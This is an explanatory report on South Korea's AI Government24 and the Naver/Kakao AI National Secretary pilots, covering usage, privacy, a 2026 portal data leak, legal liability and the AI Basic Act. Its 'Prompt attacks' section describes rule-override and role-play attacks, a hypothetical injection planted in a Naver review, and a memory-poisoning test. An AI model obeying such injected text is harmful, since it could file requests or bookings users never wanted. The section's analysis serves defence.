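Nearly a fifth of users left while waiting for the AI to respond. Many people gave up after a delay of six seconds or more when they needed something specific, such as land and property records or a seal certificate, which proves that a personal seal used to sign contracts is officially registered. People looking for benefits that suited their circumstances tended to wait longer.

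This makes sense because someone who wants a seal certificate knows that it exists and can find it through the portal's menus, so they gain little by waiting for an AI response. But someone who wants to know what help is available to a 70-year-old living alone might otherwise have to read dozens of descriptions, so a useful list is worth waiting a few more seconds for.

Users who left the AI response may still have found the right service on Government24. Where conventional results appeared beside the AI results, they could click on one while the model was still preparing its answer. It is unclear whether the 18.7% includes such cases.

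The ministry plans to speed up responses for people who want a specific document. One way would be to send recognised document names straight to the conventional search and use the language model only for longer or less clear questions. Keyword searches make up 93% of the total, so this could remove the wait for most users. It would also make the count of AI queries much smaller but more meaningful.

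### No published accuracy rate

The reported June results do not include an accuracy rate. The ministry said it would improve accuracy and minimize hallucinations through stronger guardrails and more consistent data, but without a starting figure it will be hard to tell how much accuracy has changed.

The usage figures are a poor measure of whether the service answers correctly. If it recommends the wrong benefit and the user opens the application page, the ministry's method may count this as a success. The method may also count a correct answer as a failure, since a user who is told to visit an office in person may close the page satisfied without clicking anything.

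A proper test would start with a sample of real questions, including misspelled and incomplete ones. People who know the services would decide which recommendations were correct for each question, then compare them with the AI's. The results would need to separate wrong recommendations, missed services and refusals to answer, because people may be less likely to look elsewhere after a confident wrong answer than after no answer.

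Keyword searches and natural sentences would also need separate scores here. A service that found every document searched for by its official name but failed on half of the natural sentences would still score 96.5% on a sample with the pilot's mix of queries.

### No comparable figures for Naver and KakaoTalk

No usage figures were found for the AI National Secretary, so it is unclear how many people have opened it in Naver or KakaoTalk, how many certificates it has issued or how many bookings it has made.

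According to a summary of Seoul Shinmun's August article, the Naver service handles about 100 kinds of document and 1,200 kinds of facility booking through chat. These figures count the documents and facilities on offer, not how much people have used them. 한's report on the September pension update also includes no count of users or completed requests.

In June, Hwang called AI Government24 the most used government AI service, which suggests that the AI National Secretary was used less, by whatever measure he had in mind. This is weak evidence, because he may have been counting only services on the government's own sites, and AI Government24's totals are uncertain.

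The missing figures matter because the AI National Secretary could provide better evidence of results than AI Government24. The National Secretary issues documents and makes bookings, so Naver, Kakao and the ministry could count requests that ended with a certificate or a reserved tennis court. They could also count failed identity checks and cancelled bookings. Unlike total visits or queries, these counts would show where people had trouble.

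### Issuing documents by chat

The ministry plans to let people request documents in the AI Government24 chat and receive them after an identity check, without filling in an online form. It would start with the resident registration certificate and the land register, an official record of a plot of land, and add other documents in stages.

This would turn AI Government24 from a guide into an agent. At present, the service only has to identify a suitable procedure, and the user can check the details while filling in the form. Without the form, the chat would have to collect those details. A user requesting a land register would have to specify the exact plot, and one requesting a resident registration certificate might have to choose which household details to include.

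The June results support the choice of documents. Most people searched for a procedure by name, and someone who types "resident registration certificate" probably wants the certificate more than an explanation of it. Removing the form could save them time. But people who wanted specific documents were also the least willing to wait, so they might give up on a slow conversation with several questions. The ministry will have to make the whole process, including the identity check, faster than the form it replaces.

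최 reports that people will be able to ask for documents by voice. The ministry also plans example questions and a separate screen for older people, and it wants to recommend benefits based on users' locations and interests. It is considering having the AI analyse certificates a person already has so that it can give more specific answers. For example, a certificate listing the members of a household could help the service find benefits for families with children.

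Digital Today expected the formal launch in the fourth quarter, while *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급…"프롬프트 공격 대응도 강화"* (김, 2026) said document issuing would start in December. As of 5 December 2026, there was no sign that AI Government24 had formally opened or begun issuing documents. This was not yet a delay, because the ministry had promised a December start without naming a day.

A different government-backed project, AI for All, does have a launch date, 15 December. The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) covers the science ministry's announcement about the project's services, which run on South Korean AI models. Their launch would not mean that people could get a resident registration certificate by chat on Government24.

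## What happens to personal data, and how are attacks blocked?

A certificate request in Naver or KakaoTalk leaves data with the app company, the ministry's certificate system and the organisation that receives the document. It is unclear how long Naver and Kakao keep the chats, or whether they may use them for training or advertising. AI Government24 masks personal details as they are entered and deletes them when the conversation ends.

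### The data in one certificate request

If a KakaoTalk user writes, "I need my resident registration certificate for a loan," Kakao's language model has to interpret the whole message, so Kakao receives the reason for the request as well as the name of the document. The ministry's certificate system needs only the person's identity, the type of certificate and the details to include. It is unclear whether Kakao also passes on the original message.

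When the user proves their identity, the organisation that provides the credential may learn when they used it. Deleting the certificate from the user's wallet would not remove the bank's copy.

| Data | Who holds it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Naver or Kakao | The document and sometimes the reason for needing it |
| Identity check | The credential's issuer and the service that checks it | Who made the request, and when |
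| Certificate | The ministry's wallet system and, once sent, the recipient | An address and the members of a household |
| Record of submission | The government distribution centre | Which organisation received the certificate |

The launch announcements give no retention period for any of these. Kakao has a general privacy page on what personal information it collects and how it processes it, but searches found no notice specific to the AI National Secretary. Naver's terms for the service are also unclear.

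The answers can be as sensitive as the requests. If someone checks their pension payments in Kakao's version and the answer stays in the chat history, anyone who can open the phone could read it. A certificate in the wallet has its own encryption and access log, but it is unclear whether the chat has similar protection.

### Training and advertising

Companies can use chats to improve their language models, and staff sometimes read the chats as part of this work. In March 2024 the Personal Information Protection Commission, South Korea's data protection authority, recommended that six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Naver, tell users clearly that staff may review their chats, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?*. The same article reports that AI training data included resident registration numbers. The recommendations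 came two years before the pilot, so they aren't evidence that anyone at Naver reads requests for certificates.

*Generative AI & privacy* (2026), a poster by the Commission (PIPC) and its French counterpart (CNIL), advises people to compare AI services and choose one that limits other uses of their messages. It also suggests checking the training settings, using a temporary mode and turning off chat history where possible. This advice is hard to follow with the AI National Secretary because it is unclear whether either version has such settings. People worried about this can still get the certificate from Government24 without chatting.

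The rules on training may also change. In July 2026, ZDNet Korea reported that the Commission was planning a special rule to let developers use personal data for AI that serves the public interest, if they adopt safeguards suited to the project. An assistant for public services might qualify, but the announcement does not link the rule to the pilots.

Kakao's guide says the company uses behavioural and demographic data to estimate people's age group, gender, region and interests, then shows them personalised ads on its own and its partners' services. It also sends some of these ads through KakaoTalk channels. The AI National Secretary is a KakaoTalk channel too, though it has an official purpose.

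A request for loan documents would be useful to an advertiser because it suggests the person is about to borrow money. There is no evidence that Kakao uses such requests for advertising, but it is unclear whether its rules prevent it. Naver and Kakao could clarify this with one sentence in the chat window saying whether they use these conversations for ads or training.

### Masking and deletion in AI Government24

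Masking hides personal details in a message. For example, software can recognise a resident registration number by its format and replace the digits with asterisks. 한's report on the June briefing says AI Government24 automatically masks personal and sensitive information on entry and destroys it as soon as the conversation ends.

Numbers with a fixed format are easy to mask. Other personal information is harder to handle because the service may need it to give a useful answer. The 70-year-old in the ministry's example wrote that they lived alone, and the service needed that detail to recommend the right benefits.

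Details like these can identify someone when combined. In *공공부문 AI 보안, N2SF 2.0 제정 필요성…AI시대 새로운 안전장치*, 정 (2026) describes a civil servant who removes the registration numbers and the organisation's name from a report before pasting it into an AI service. The AI may still work out the missing information from the rest of the text. Similarly, a message to AI Government24 that mentions a small village, a rare illness and a recent death could identify one family without naming anyone.

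The ministry probably keeps at least some messages after masking, and deletes only the personal details that its software has recognised. It presented the 70-year-old's message as a case from the live service and reproduced it word for word, including the spelling mistake. Hwang told the same briefing that the data building up from the service would help to improve it. Keeping masked messages would be a reasonable way to find errors, but it offers less privacy than deleting the whole conversation.

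The features planned for December and after will make masking harder. If the AI starts analysing people's existing certificates, it will need to read details that masking would normally hide, since a household certificate is almost entirely names, addresses and dates of birth. To make recommendations based on location and interests, the service would also have to ask for these details each time or store them.

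### Prompt attacks

During the pilot, the ministry found that people were sending abuse, illegal requests and prompt attacks to AI Government24. A prompt attack is text meant to make a language model disregard its operator's rules. The model receives both the rules and the user's message as text, and it doesn't always give the rules priority. An attacker might tell the model that the rules no longer apply, or ask it to play a character who has no rules.

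The attacker can also be someone other than the user. If a model reads a web page or document while preparing an answer, instructions hidden there can influence it. In theory, a restaurant owner could post a Naver review telling the model to recommend that restaurant above all others to people who book a facility nearby. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this.

The damage from an attack depends on what the model can do. A successful attack on AI Government24 might produce an offensive reply or send someone to the wrong page. An attack on the AI National Secretary could make it request a certificate, book a facility or, in Kakao's version, start a pension application without the user wanting it.

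South Korea's AI Safety Institute, part of the Ministry of Science and ICT, tested language models that make decisions and act on their own. None fully blocked outside attacks, according to 이데일리's *AI 해킹 막을 모델 없다…잘못된 정보 심자 91.2%가 공격자 뜻대로* (2026). When testers planted false information in the long-term memory of seven models, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. It is unclear whether HyperCLOVA X or Kanana was among the seven. The pilots follow a more fixed sequence of steps than a fully independent agent, so attacks on them could succeed much less often.

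Deletion helps protect against attacks on an assistant's memory. If nothing from a conversation carries over to the next one, an attacker can't plant a false statement today that changes an answer next week. An assistant that remembers a person's interests and circumstances would lose some of this protection.

No model in the test resisted every attack, so it is safer to put limits in ordinary software that the model can't override. The identity check is one such limit. Another is that Naver delivers directly only to recipients that have registered in advance, which should stop a manipulated model from using direct delivery to send a certificate to a stranger. A confirmation screen produced by ordinary software would show the user the document and the recipient, giving them a chance to stop a mistake or an attack.

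### What the guardrails catch

The ministry added a guardrail to AI Government24 in response to this misuse, while Kakao had one, Kanana Safeguard, from the start. It is an AI model specialised for Korean that detects harmful content and "risky requests", according to Lee's report for Edaily.

A filter specialised in Korean should help, because people can disguise an insult or an illegal request with slang, unusual spacing or altered letters that a filter trained mostly on English might miss. Filtering is harder for a public service, which also has to accept genuine spelling mistakes.

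Kakao's launch announcement says the guardrail provides a level of safety suitable for public services, but gives no test results. A useful test would count both the harmful requests it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. People seeking help with drug addiction or domestic violence may need the service more than most, but may use words that a crude filter would reject.

Neither Kakao's announcement nor Lee's report explains whether "risky requests" include prompt attacks. A guardrail that looks for harmful language would miss some of the most serious misuse. If a thief used someone else's phone to ask for a resident registration certificate, only the identity check could stop the request, because nothing in its wording would look suspicious.

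The Asia Business Daily's launch report doesn't describe the security measures that followed the consultation with the National Intelligence Service, South Korea's intelligence agency. It is unclear whether the agency tested the two companies' models, examined their connections to government systems or only gave advice, so the consultation is weak evidence that the service can resist attacks.

### The Government24 leak of August 2026

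Guardrails protect only the chat, and attackers can look for weaknesses elsewhere on the same portal. On 17 August 2026 the ministry discovered that someone had illegally accessed Government24 and taken data (한, 2026, *개인정보 유출된 정부24, AI로 보안관제 강화*). The ministry estimated that the leak affected about 100 people, but could not establish exactly who.

The stolen data came from a server's memory, which temporarily holds the information the server is working on. Memory contains fragments of many tasks, so it is hard to match each piece to a person. 조 (2026), in *정부24 해킹, 뒤늦게 알려졌다… 민감한 개인정보 유출 추정*, reported an estimated loss of 36 resident registration numbers and 55 IDs and passwords, and said the attacker had exploited a weakness in Government24's children's portal. By 28 September the ministry had received no reports of misuse.

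None of this coverage connects the leak to AI Government24. But the incident shows that deleting data after a conversation offers only limited protection, because the text must pass through a server's memory during the conversation. Masking the data early enough offers more protection against this kind of theft.

The leak became widely known only about a month after the ministry discovered it (이데일리, *과징금 맞고도 또 뚫린 정부24…개인정보 유출 한달 뒤 알려져*, 2026). At a parliamentary audit on 6 October, lawmakers criticised the ministry's response, including its decision to post the notice for only 30 days (이데일리, *2500만 국민 쓰는 정부24 정보 유출…행안위 국감 "공지 딱 30일만" 질타*, 2026).

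The ministry fixed the weakness. Staff used to examine suspicious activity on the portal before blocking it, but an AI system now blocks it first and staff check afterwards. This should stop attacks sooner, though it could lock out legitimate users until someone reviews the decision.

The Commission had penalised the ministry over Government24 before the August leak. The ministry had failed to find and fix a weakness in the identity check on a page where people track their new identity cards. It had also been slow to notify people about a leak involving wrongly issued documents from a service linked to the Ministry of Education. The AI National Secretary also checks identity and issues documents, so errors in either step could expose personal data even if the language model works perfectly.

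Human error is the most common cause of leaks at public bodies. Of the 144 penalties the Commission issued for such leaks between 2022 and August 2026, 86 involved staff mistakes and 37 involved hacking, according to *공공기관 개인정보 유출 10건 중 6건은 '업무 실수'…징계권고 6%뿐* (김, 2026). But hacking exposed about 6 million of the 9 million leaked records, averaging some 160,000 per case, compared with 16,000 for a staff mistake. A system that connects many offices to two very large apps therefore needs protection against rare but large attacks as well as everyday staff mistakes.

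### What the law requires

Under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, an organisation that suffers a data leak can avoid a fine if it took the necessary safety measures, the lawyer 한재현 explained in an October 2026 column. The courts consider what protection people could reasonably expect, given the technology available at the time. Following the government's checklist may not be enough if the organisation neglected an obvious precaution.

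In September 2026, the maximum fine for companies rose to 10% of total revenue in the most serious cases, such as a leak that harms at least 10 million people, or repeated intentional or grossly negligent violations within three years. A leak affecting about a fifth of KakaoTalk's users could reach the 10 million threshold. Penalties are a weaker deterrent for ministries, because public bodies pay fines from their budgets and only 9 of the 144 penalties in the Commission's figures included a recommendation for disciplinary action.

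Access records show who opened personal data and when, so they are important evidence when something goes wrong. Since 31 October, organisations have been able to set their own schedule for reviewing these records, which they previously had to do every month. 한재현 advises organisations to document what they check and why.

### The Commission's position on AI agents

Privacy rules often rely on consent. A user accepts the terms when they start using a service, and the company handles their data within those terms. Consent works less well for an agent, because the user may not know which records it will open to carry out a request.

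Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the Commission, told the Global AI Privacy Forum in September 2026 that one-time consent was not enough for AI agents. She argued that organisations should continually check that an agent is using its powers properly, and be able to prove it. Financial News interpreted this to mean that users should be able to see what they have authorised an assistant to do and which information it has used.

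The certificate system already does part of this by recording where each certificate goes. The chat services could add a similar history, listing each request, the records the agent opened and the organisations that received them. A user who saw a pension check they hadn't requested would then know something was wrong.

On 7 December 2026 Song said the Commission would issue privacy guidelines for AI agents before the end of the month. According to Segye Ilbo, she said an agent should have access only to the information it needs to carry out an instruction. Under that rule, a request to book a tennis court through the AI National Secretary wouldn't give the model access to someone's pension record. The rule could also mean leaving household members' full registration numbers off a certificate if the bank doesn't need them.

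Song wants to clarify as far as possible how existing law applies to agents, while considering new technology and international rules. The guidelines would therefore be more useful if they covered ordinary cases, such as how long a company may keep a chat after issuing a certificate.

The guidelines will arrive at about the same time as AI for All, which three groups led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT are building. In late November, the government agency supporting that project was still discussing privacy and safety measures with the three groups, according to *전화·포털·카톡 'AI비서' 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026). The first version will mainly be a chatbot, and specialised agents will follow in 2027, so the companies will have some time to apply the guidelines before their assistants begin to act for users.

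## Who is responsible when the assistant is wrong?

If a language model misunderstands a request in Naver or KakaoTalk, complaints would naturally go to the company that runs the app. The office that holds the record should correct mistakes in a certificate, and complaints about advice in AI Government24 should go to the ministry. It is much less clear who would pay if an error cost someone money. South Korea's general AI law mainly covers what operators must do before anything goes wrong, and proposals on compensation are at an early stage.

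### A wrong certificate

Suppose someone needs the household certificate for a loan and gets the one-person extract. They can usually fix this themselves by asking for the right document, which takes a few minutes and may mean paying a second fee. The mistake is more serious if they notice it late. A tenant whose bank rejects the extract on the day the landlord expects the deposit could lose the flat.

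If the model chooses the wrong document after a clear request, the mistake is in Naver's or Kakao's product. If the certificate shows an old address after the person has updated it, the local authority's record is wrong, and a paper copy from the community centre would have the same error. If the file goes to the wrong bank, the fault could be in the app or in the ministry's system.

The user sees only a chat window and may not be able to tell these cases apart. It would help if whoever first received a complaint had to pass it on, but it is unclear whether the ministry and the companies have agreed to this.

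### A missed benefit

Bad advice about a benefit can cost more, because the user may not discover the mistake for months. Suppose a benefit pays 300,000 won a month from the month of application, and AI Government24 leads someone to believe they are too young for it. If they find out five months later, they have lost 1.5 million won. If the benefit had an application deadline, they may get nothing.

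If an AI service gives a user the wrong deadline for a benefit, the office in charge can still consider a new application, but it may have no power to waive the deadline for that reason. The user would then need a claim against whoever gave the advice. They would probably have to show what the assistant wrote, that they relied on it, and that they would otherwise have received the money.

It could be hard to prove even what the assistant wrote. AI Government24 deletes personal details when the conversation ends, so the ministry may not be able to link any remaining text to the person who complains. A user who didn't take a screenshot would then have little evidence.

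The ministry runs the service, but the description of a benefit may come from another public body. If the assistant gives a wrong date, the ministry could blame that body for supplying it, and the body could blame the model for misreading it. A link to the official page beside each answer would help settle this, as long as someone could see the page as it was on the day of the answer.

### An application nobody meant to make

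People can use Kakao's version of the AI National Secretary to apply to join the national pension voluntarily. If someone asks "Should I join the national pension?", the model could treat this request for advice as an instruction to apply. Unless a later step caught the error, the person could end up owing monthly contributions. AI Government24 cannot yet make this mistake, because users fill in the form themselves.

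The person would have to ask the pension authority to cancel the enrolment. But Kakao holds the record of the chat, which shows whether they asked to join. They may therefore need help from both organisations, and each could blame the other.

The same risk could reach the government's own portal once AI Government24 begins handling requests itself, although an unwanted certificate should do little harm.

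In November 2026, experts raised the same questions about AI for All, the separate government-backed assistant. They said the government needs to decide whether the AI company or the public body is responsible for wrong advice and unintended applications, Financial News reported. The experts also wanted users to know where to object and how to get compensation.

### Permission to pass on official requests

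The ministry has given Naver and Kakao access to particular services through the October 2025 agreement and the programming interfaces it offers to private apps. It is unclear which legal provision this access relies on, or what the agreement says about paying for mistakes.

Access to one service doesn't give a company a general right to deal with the state on a user's behalf. An industry source told Financial News that the government had no uniform standard for how much access private AI services could have to public data and administrative systems. Public bodies say they cannot give private companies blanket access to their records, and each use has to meet the legal conditions for that kind of data. For example, permission to fetch a resident registration certificate would not cover tax records.

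Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration lets an authority make decisions with a fully automated system, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. But Kakao only delivers the pension application, and the pension authority decides what to do with it, so Article 20 is of little help to someone who never wanted to apply.

### The AI Basic Act

The AI Basic Act is South Korea's general law on artificial intelligence. Financial News gives its start date as July 2026, but the news article *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) gives it as January.

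The Act as a whole took effect on 22 January 2026, as the law firm Shin & Kim confirms in *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* (2026). Parts of its latest amendment took effect the same day. The official entry from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) dates the original Act to 21 January 2025 and that amendment, Act No. 21311, to 20 January 2026. The parts of the amendment that needed more detailed rules were due to follow on 21 July, according to another Shin & Kim briefing from May. This probably explains the later date in the press.

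The amendment mostly promotes the use of AI. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the amendment created a legal basis for a national AI research institute, for using the public sector to encourage innovation, and for improving access for vulnerable groups. Public bodies must now prioritize AI products when buying goods and services.

The Act's main duties depend on the kind of AI. Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and high-impact AI can seriously affect people's lives or rights. The table follows *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Choi, Han and colleagues, 2026), written by four lawyers at the firm Lee & Ko.

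| Duty of the operator | Generative AI | High-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that the service uses AI | Yes | Yes |
| Label the output as AI-generated | Yes | Only if it is also generative |
| Plan how to explain results and the main criteria behind them | No | Yes |
| Arrange human supervision | No | Yes |
| Plan how to protect users | No | Yes |
| Keep records for five years | No | Yes |

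Both pilots use language models to write replies, so the duties for generative AI should apply to them. A resident registration certificate would not need a label, because the ministry's system creates it from official records.

An operator that fails to give notice risks a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000). But the Ministry of Science and ICT has put off enforcement for at least a year, so fines are unlikely before late January 2027. Fines would do little for someone who missed a benefit. The Act has articles on investigations, criminal penalties and fines, but none with a heading about compensation.

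### Are the pilots "high-impact"?

The science ministry's guidelines set a two-part test for high-impact AI, according to the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee's *Determining High-Impact Artificial Intelligence*. The system must be likely to significantly affect human life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or to put them at risk. Its use must also fall within one of the areas listed in the Act.

One of those areas covers decisions public bodies make that affect citizens. CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists examples such as checking whether someone qualifies for a public service and collecting charges for it. According to a summary by NYCU, a university in Taiwan, the area includes local governments and public institutions as well as the state.

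Booking a tennis court would almost certainly fail the first part of the test. Issuing a certificate probably falls outside the category too, because the model only helps choose the document.

AI Government24 is a harder case. It only recommends benefits, so on a narrow reading it makes no decision. But if its bad advice leads someone to think they don't qualify, they may never apply, and the effect is the same as a refusal.

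Kakao's pension service may come closest to being high-impact, because people can use it to check whether they qualify to join. The case would be weaker if ordinary software applied the pension rules and the language model only explained the result.

The pilots probably fall outside the category for now. That could change if AI Government24 starts analysing people's certificates to work out which benefits suit them. Shin & Kim explain that operators can assess whether their own systems qualify or ask a government body to confirm it. It is unclear whether the ministry, Naver or Kakao has done either.

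A high-impact classification would require operators to keep records for five years, which could supply the missing evidence when someone tries to prove that they got bad advice. AI Government24 would then have to reconcile that duty with its promise to delete personal details after each conversation.

### How far the law binds the state

The AI Basic Act applies to "AI business operators". National institutions as well as companies can count as AI developers under the Act, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, so the ministry may have to follow it in running AI Government24. Naver and Kakao are the obvious operators of their own versions of the AI National Secretary.

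A second law, on AI and data in public administration, deals specifically with public bodies. Its amended version took effect on 28 August 2026. A public body that uses AI to make policy or decisions keeps the final authority and responsibility under this law, as 이 (2026) reported in *공공기관도 AI로 정책 결정…책임은 누가 지나*. The body must also consider privacy, bias and transparency.

A benefits office that refused an application on an AI system's advice could not pass responsibility to the software. This rule is less helpful to someone who never applied because AI Government24 gave them a wrong answer, since the office made no decision in their case. It is unclear whether general guidance in a chat counts as using AI for "decision-making".

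The National Assembly Research Service, which advises lawmakers, says the law also leaves it unclear who is responsible at each stage, from collecting data to running the AI. For decisions with a major effect on people's rights or duties, it recommended a legal procedure for a person to review and correct the AI's judgment, and another for citizens to object and request a new review.

In September 2026, Cha Ji-ho of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers introduced a bill that would let people demand an explanation or a new review of an AI judgment in public services, according to *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의…공공서비스·국민 권리 강화* (김, 2026). A right to review or explanation would be most useful to someone an AI system had wrongly judged ineligible. A new review could correct the judgment, but it would not necessarily replace money already lost.

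### Ethics standards and impact assessments

On 25 August 2026, three days before the law on public administration took effect, the ministry told the cabinet that it planned to introduce ethics standards and an impact assessment for public AI, 박 reported. The law provides for both. The assessment looks at how a system could affect people's basic rights.

The ethics standards seem to have been ready by late November, because the ministry used them to draw up the design guidelines it announced then. They are separate from the *Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Principles* (2026), which the government published on 21 August for everyone who develops or uses AI.

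There is less evidence of progress on the impact assessment. The pilots had been open for more than five months when the law took effect, and there was no sign that either had undergone one. AI Government24's formal opening would be a sensible time to do the assessment, since the service will then begin issuing documents.

Even so, a single assessment before launch might miss many problems. The Research Service warned that the exemptions were broad and that the assessments focused on the period before launch, with too little checking for errors and bias afterwards. In AI Government24, a benefit's rules could change a month after the assessment and make a correct answer wrong.

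### The design standards of November 2026

The most detailed rules so far concern how public AI services should deal with their users. On 24 November 2026 the ministry announced a guideline for central agencies, local governments and public institutions, according to *AI가 안내하고 국민이 선택한다…행안부, 공공 AI 서비스 기준 마련* (한, 2026). It applies first to conversational services.

The guideline contains 29 design criteria, six of which set the AI's role, attitude and tone. At the start of a conversation, the service must identify itself as AI and tell the user which tasks it can help with. It must treat everyone fairly and put difficult administrative terms into plain language.

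The other 23 criteria follow the user from opening the service to correcting the result. In the ministry's example, someone asks for a comparison of housing support for young people:

1. The service explains why it needs to know where the person lives.
2. The person decides whether to provide that information.
3. The service shows who can get each type of support, what it offers and how to qualify, along with its sources.
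4. The person can change the details and see new results.

If there is an error, or if the person doesn't want to use AI, they must be able to get the service another way or ask a human adviser for help.

These rules could keep some people from missing benefits. Someone who sees the age limit and its source might notice that the AI has misread it, and an adviser could check before the deadline passes. The guideline is less useful after a loss, since access to an adviser does not include a right to compensation.

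The ministry has divided the criteria into 99 requirements, 80 mandatory and 19 recommended, and added 148 items for agencies to check. It is unclear what happens to an agency that ignores a mandatory requirement. By February 2027 the ministry plans to add accessibility rules, such as button descriptions and keyboard control.

The guideline was written for services like AI Government24. Naver and Kakao may not have to follow it, because the ministry addressed it to public bodies. The ministry could require them to follow it as a condition of access to the certificate system, which would give users the same basic protections in all three services.

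The ministry also plans to extend the guideline to agents that make decisions and act by themselves. Until then, the guideline is better suited to cases where the assistant gives wrong advice than to cases where it submits an application the user never wanted.

### The National Assembly exchange on AI for All

On 23 October 2026, Kim Jang-kyum of the People Power Party asked the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who would compensate users harmed by errors in AI for All. Kim gave the example of an older person who gets wrong advice about how to receive the basic pension, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*.

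Each group building the service includes several companies and may use more than one language model. Kim argued that this made it unclear who was responsible. Citing the Research Service, he said the state could hardly compensate users directly, although the name "AI for All" and the government's leading role might make people expect it to.

Bae replied that a company was still providing the service, however many models it used. He promised to clarify how the participating companies would share responsibility.

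The science ministry then gave a written answer, which 서 (2026) reported on 6 November in *정부, '모두의 AI' 피해 책임 '이용약관'에 명시 추진*. The ministry planned to discuss terms of use under which the companies would receive reports of harm, investigate them and handle compensation. It was also considering how users could see or obtain the records they needed to prove their case. Kim wanted access to those records to be a legal right, and said he would consider changing the law if necessary.

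The exchange was about a different service under a different ministry, so Bae's promise does not cover the AI National Secretary or AI Government24. But the AI National Secretary also has an official name and private operators, so its users could just as easily assume that the state would pay. Bae's answer is easier to apply to the AI National Secretary, because Naver and Kakao each run their own chat on their own language model.

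It is much less relevant to AI Government24, which a ministry provides. Neither report gives the Research Service's legal reasoning, so it is hard to tell whether its doubts about direct compensation would also apply to a service the state runs itself.

The proposal on records would be useful for all of these services. Kakao leads one of the AI for All groups, so if it has to give AI for All users their chat records, it could offer the same to AI National Secretary users.

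### When the user has pressed "confirm"

A confirmation screen protects users, but it could also give a company a defence. If the screen read "resident registration extract" and the user pressed "confirm", the company could argue that the user had accepted the error.

Park Tae-woong, who heads the public-sector group of the National AI Strategy Committee, said at a conference on 12 November 2026 that companies should not escape responsibility just because they had disclosed the use of AI or the user had clicked to confirm (안, 2026, *"AI가 멋대로 결제해도 이용자 책임?⋯사업자가 1차 책임져야"*). If an agent makes a transaction that goes beyond the user's explicit instructions, Park wants the agent's provider and the payment company to be responsible first.

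This seems fair when the screen is vague or the user cannot reasonably spot the problem. It is less convincing when the screen clearly shows the document and the recipient, because the user can then judge better than the company what they need.

Researchers at the Korea Information Society Development Institute, a government-funded body, are drafting a guide for companies that offer agents. The guide would have these companies tell users what the agent may do, when it needs approval, how to see what it has done, how to stop it, and how to complain. The institute did not expect to publish it in 2026.

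A planned law on protecting users of AI services could go further. The Broadcasting Media Communications Commission has had a group of experts working on it since 2024. *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽⋯챗봇 과몰입 막고 에이전트 통제권 보장* (서, 2026) describes the outline presented on 30 November. An agent would have to stay within the authority the user had given it, ask before important actions, keep a record of them and stop immediately when told.

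If an agent acted without confirmation and caused harm, the law would presume the company was at fault. In the case of the unwanted pension application, Kakao would have to show that it had not been negligent. The presumption would not help a user who had pressed "confirm" on a misleading screen.

Industry representatives worried about overlapping rules. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association's research arm said a company could become responsible for technical features it could not change if another company had built the model. This objection is weaker for the AI National Secretary because Naver and Kakao use models they developed themselves.

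Lawmakers have also proposed changes to the AI Basic Act. One bill from June 2026 would make operators set limits on an agent's authority in advance and manage the risk of malfunctions when it connects to outside systems, 안 reported in August. Another, from July, would require public bodies to carry out security reviews and control what their AI systems can access.

None of this is likely to be ready when AI Government24 begins issuing documents. At the 30 November discussion, senior prosecutor Shin Hye-jin expected consultations between ministries alone to take several years.

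## Why run a public service inside private apps, and whom does that leave out?

The ministry put the AI National Secretary in Naver and KakaoTalk because most South Koreans already use these apps. People don't have to install another government app, but the service now depends on two companies with other products to promote. People without a smartphone or an account still need a computer, a kiosk or a public office, even with the new voice feature.

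### The ministry's case

The argument for running public services inside private apps predates the chat service. According to the World Bank slides on the 2021 alerts, people had to search for the right government system themselves, and public bodies should use private digital services that the public already knows.

South Korea has more than 670 government apps, according to *Delivering human-centred and proactive public services*, a chapter of the OECD's review of Korean digital government. Someone who needs a certificate every year or two has little reason to install any of them.

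The alerts are some evidence that people prefer familiar apps, since only 2% of subscribers chose to get the COVID-19 relief notices by text message. This is weaker evidence for the chat service, because reading a notice is much easier than requesting a document.

By June 2024 people were also using private apps to pay taxes, book vehicle inspections and renew passports, and the ministry was aiming for 220 such services by 2026. The OECD thinks this worked because Naver and Kakao were already part of daily life, and suspects that other countries would find it hard to copy.

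The companies also supply the language models, which they adapted for public services, so the ministry doesn't have to build its own or compete with private employers for scarce AI staff. But the pilot makes the government more reliant on outside providers, although the OECD advised it to rely on them less and strengthen its own skills.

The ministry's work report, *2026년 행정안전부(경찰청·소방청) 업무보고* (2026), gives one figure on public reaction to the service, 89.8% positive responses, from a progress review dated 26 May. The report doesn't give the number of responses or the question asked. If the ministry asked only people who had just received a certificate, the figure would leave out everyone who gave up earlier.

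### Who pays?

It is unclear whether the ministry pays Naver and Kakao anything for the pilot under the October 2025 agreement.

Someone has to pay for the engineers and for the computing power that each message uses. If the companies pay, they presumably expect something in return, such as more time spent in their apps or an early lead in AI agents. They might also cut the service back if it stopped being worth the expense. If the ministry pays, the public has a stronger claim to know the price and whether other companies could have bid.

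The government has a quick way to buy such services. The OECD's *Leveraging AI for government transformation* describes a contracting system through which public bodies can already get AI services from Naver and KakaoTalk. There is no evidence that the pilot used this system.

The funding of AI for All is clearer. The government helps its operators pay for AI chips and inference (running a finished model to answer users). In return, at least 80% of the models must be South Korean, according to *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026).

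### When the app or the data centre fails

The most obvious objection to using private apps is that people can lose access to public services when a company's systems fail. On 15 October 2022, a fire at a data centre run by SK C&C cut power to Kakao's servers. KakaoTalk was down for about ten hours, and some of Kakao's other services took days to return. People couldn't pay with Kakao or call its taxis, and many couldn't log in to other companies' sites with their Kakao accounts. Naver also had servers in the building, but it was less affected because it could run more of its services from elsewhere.

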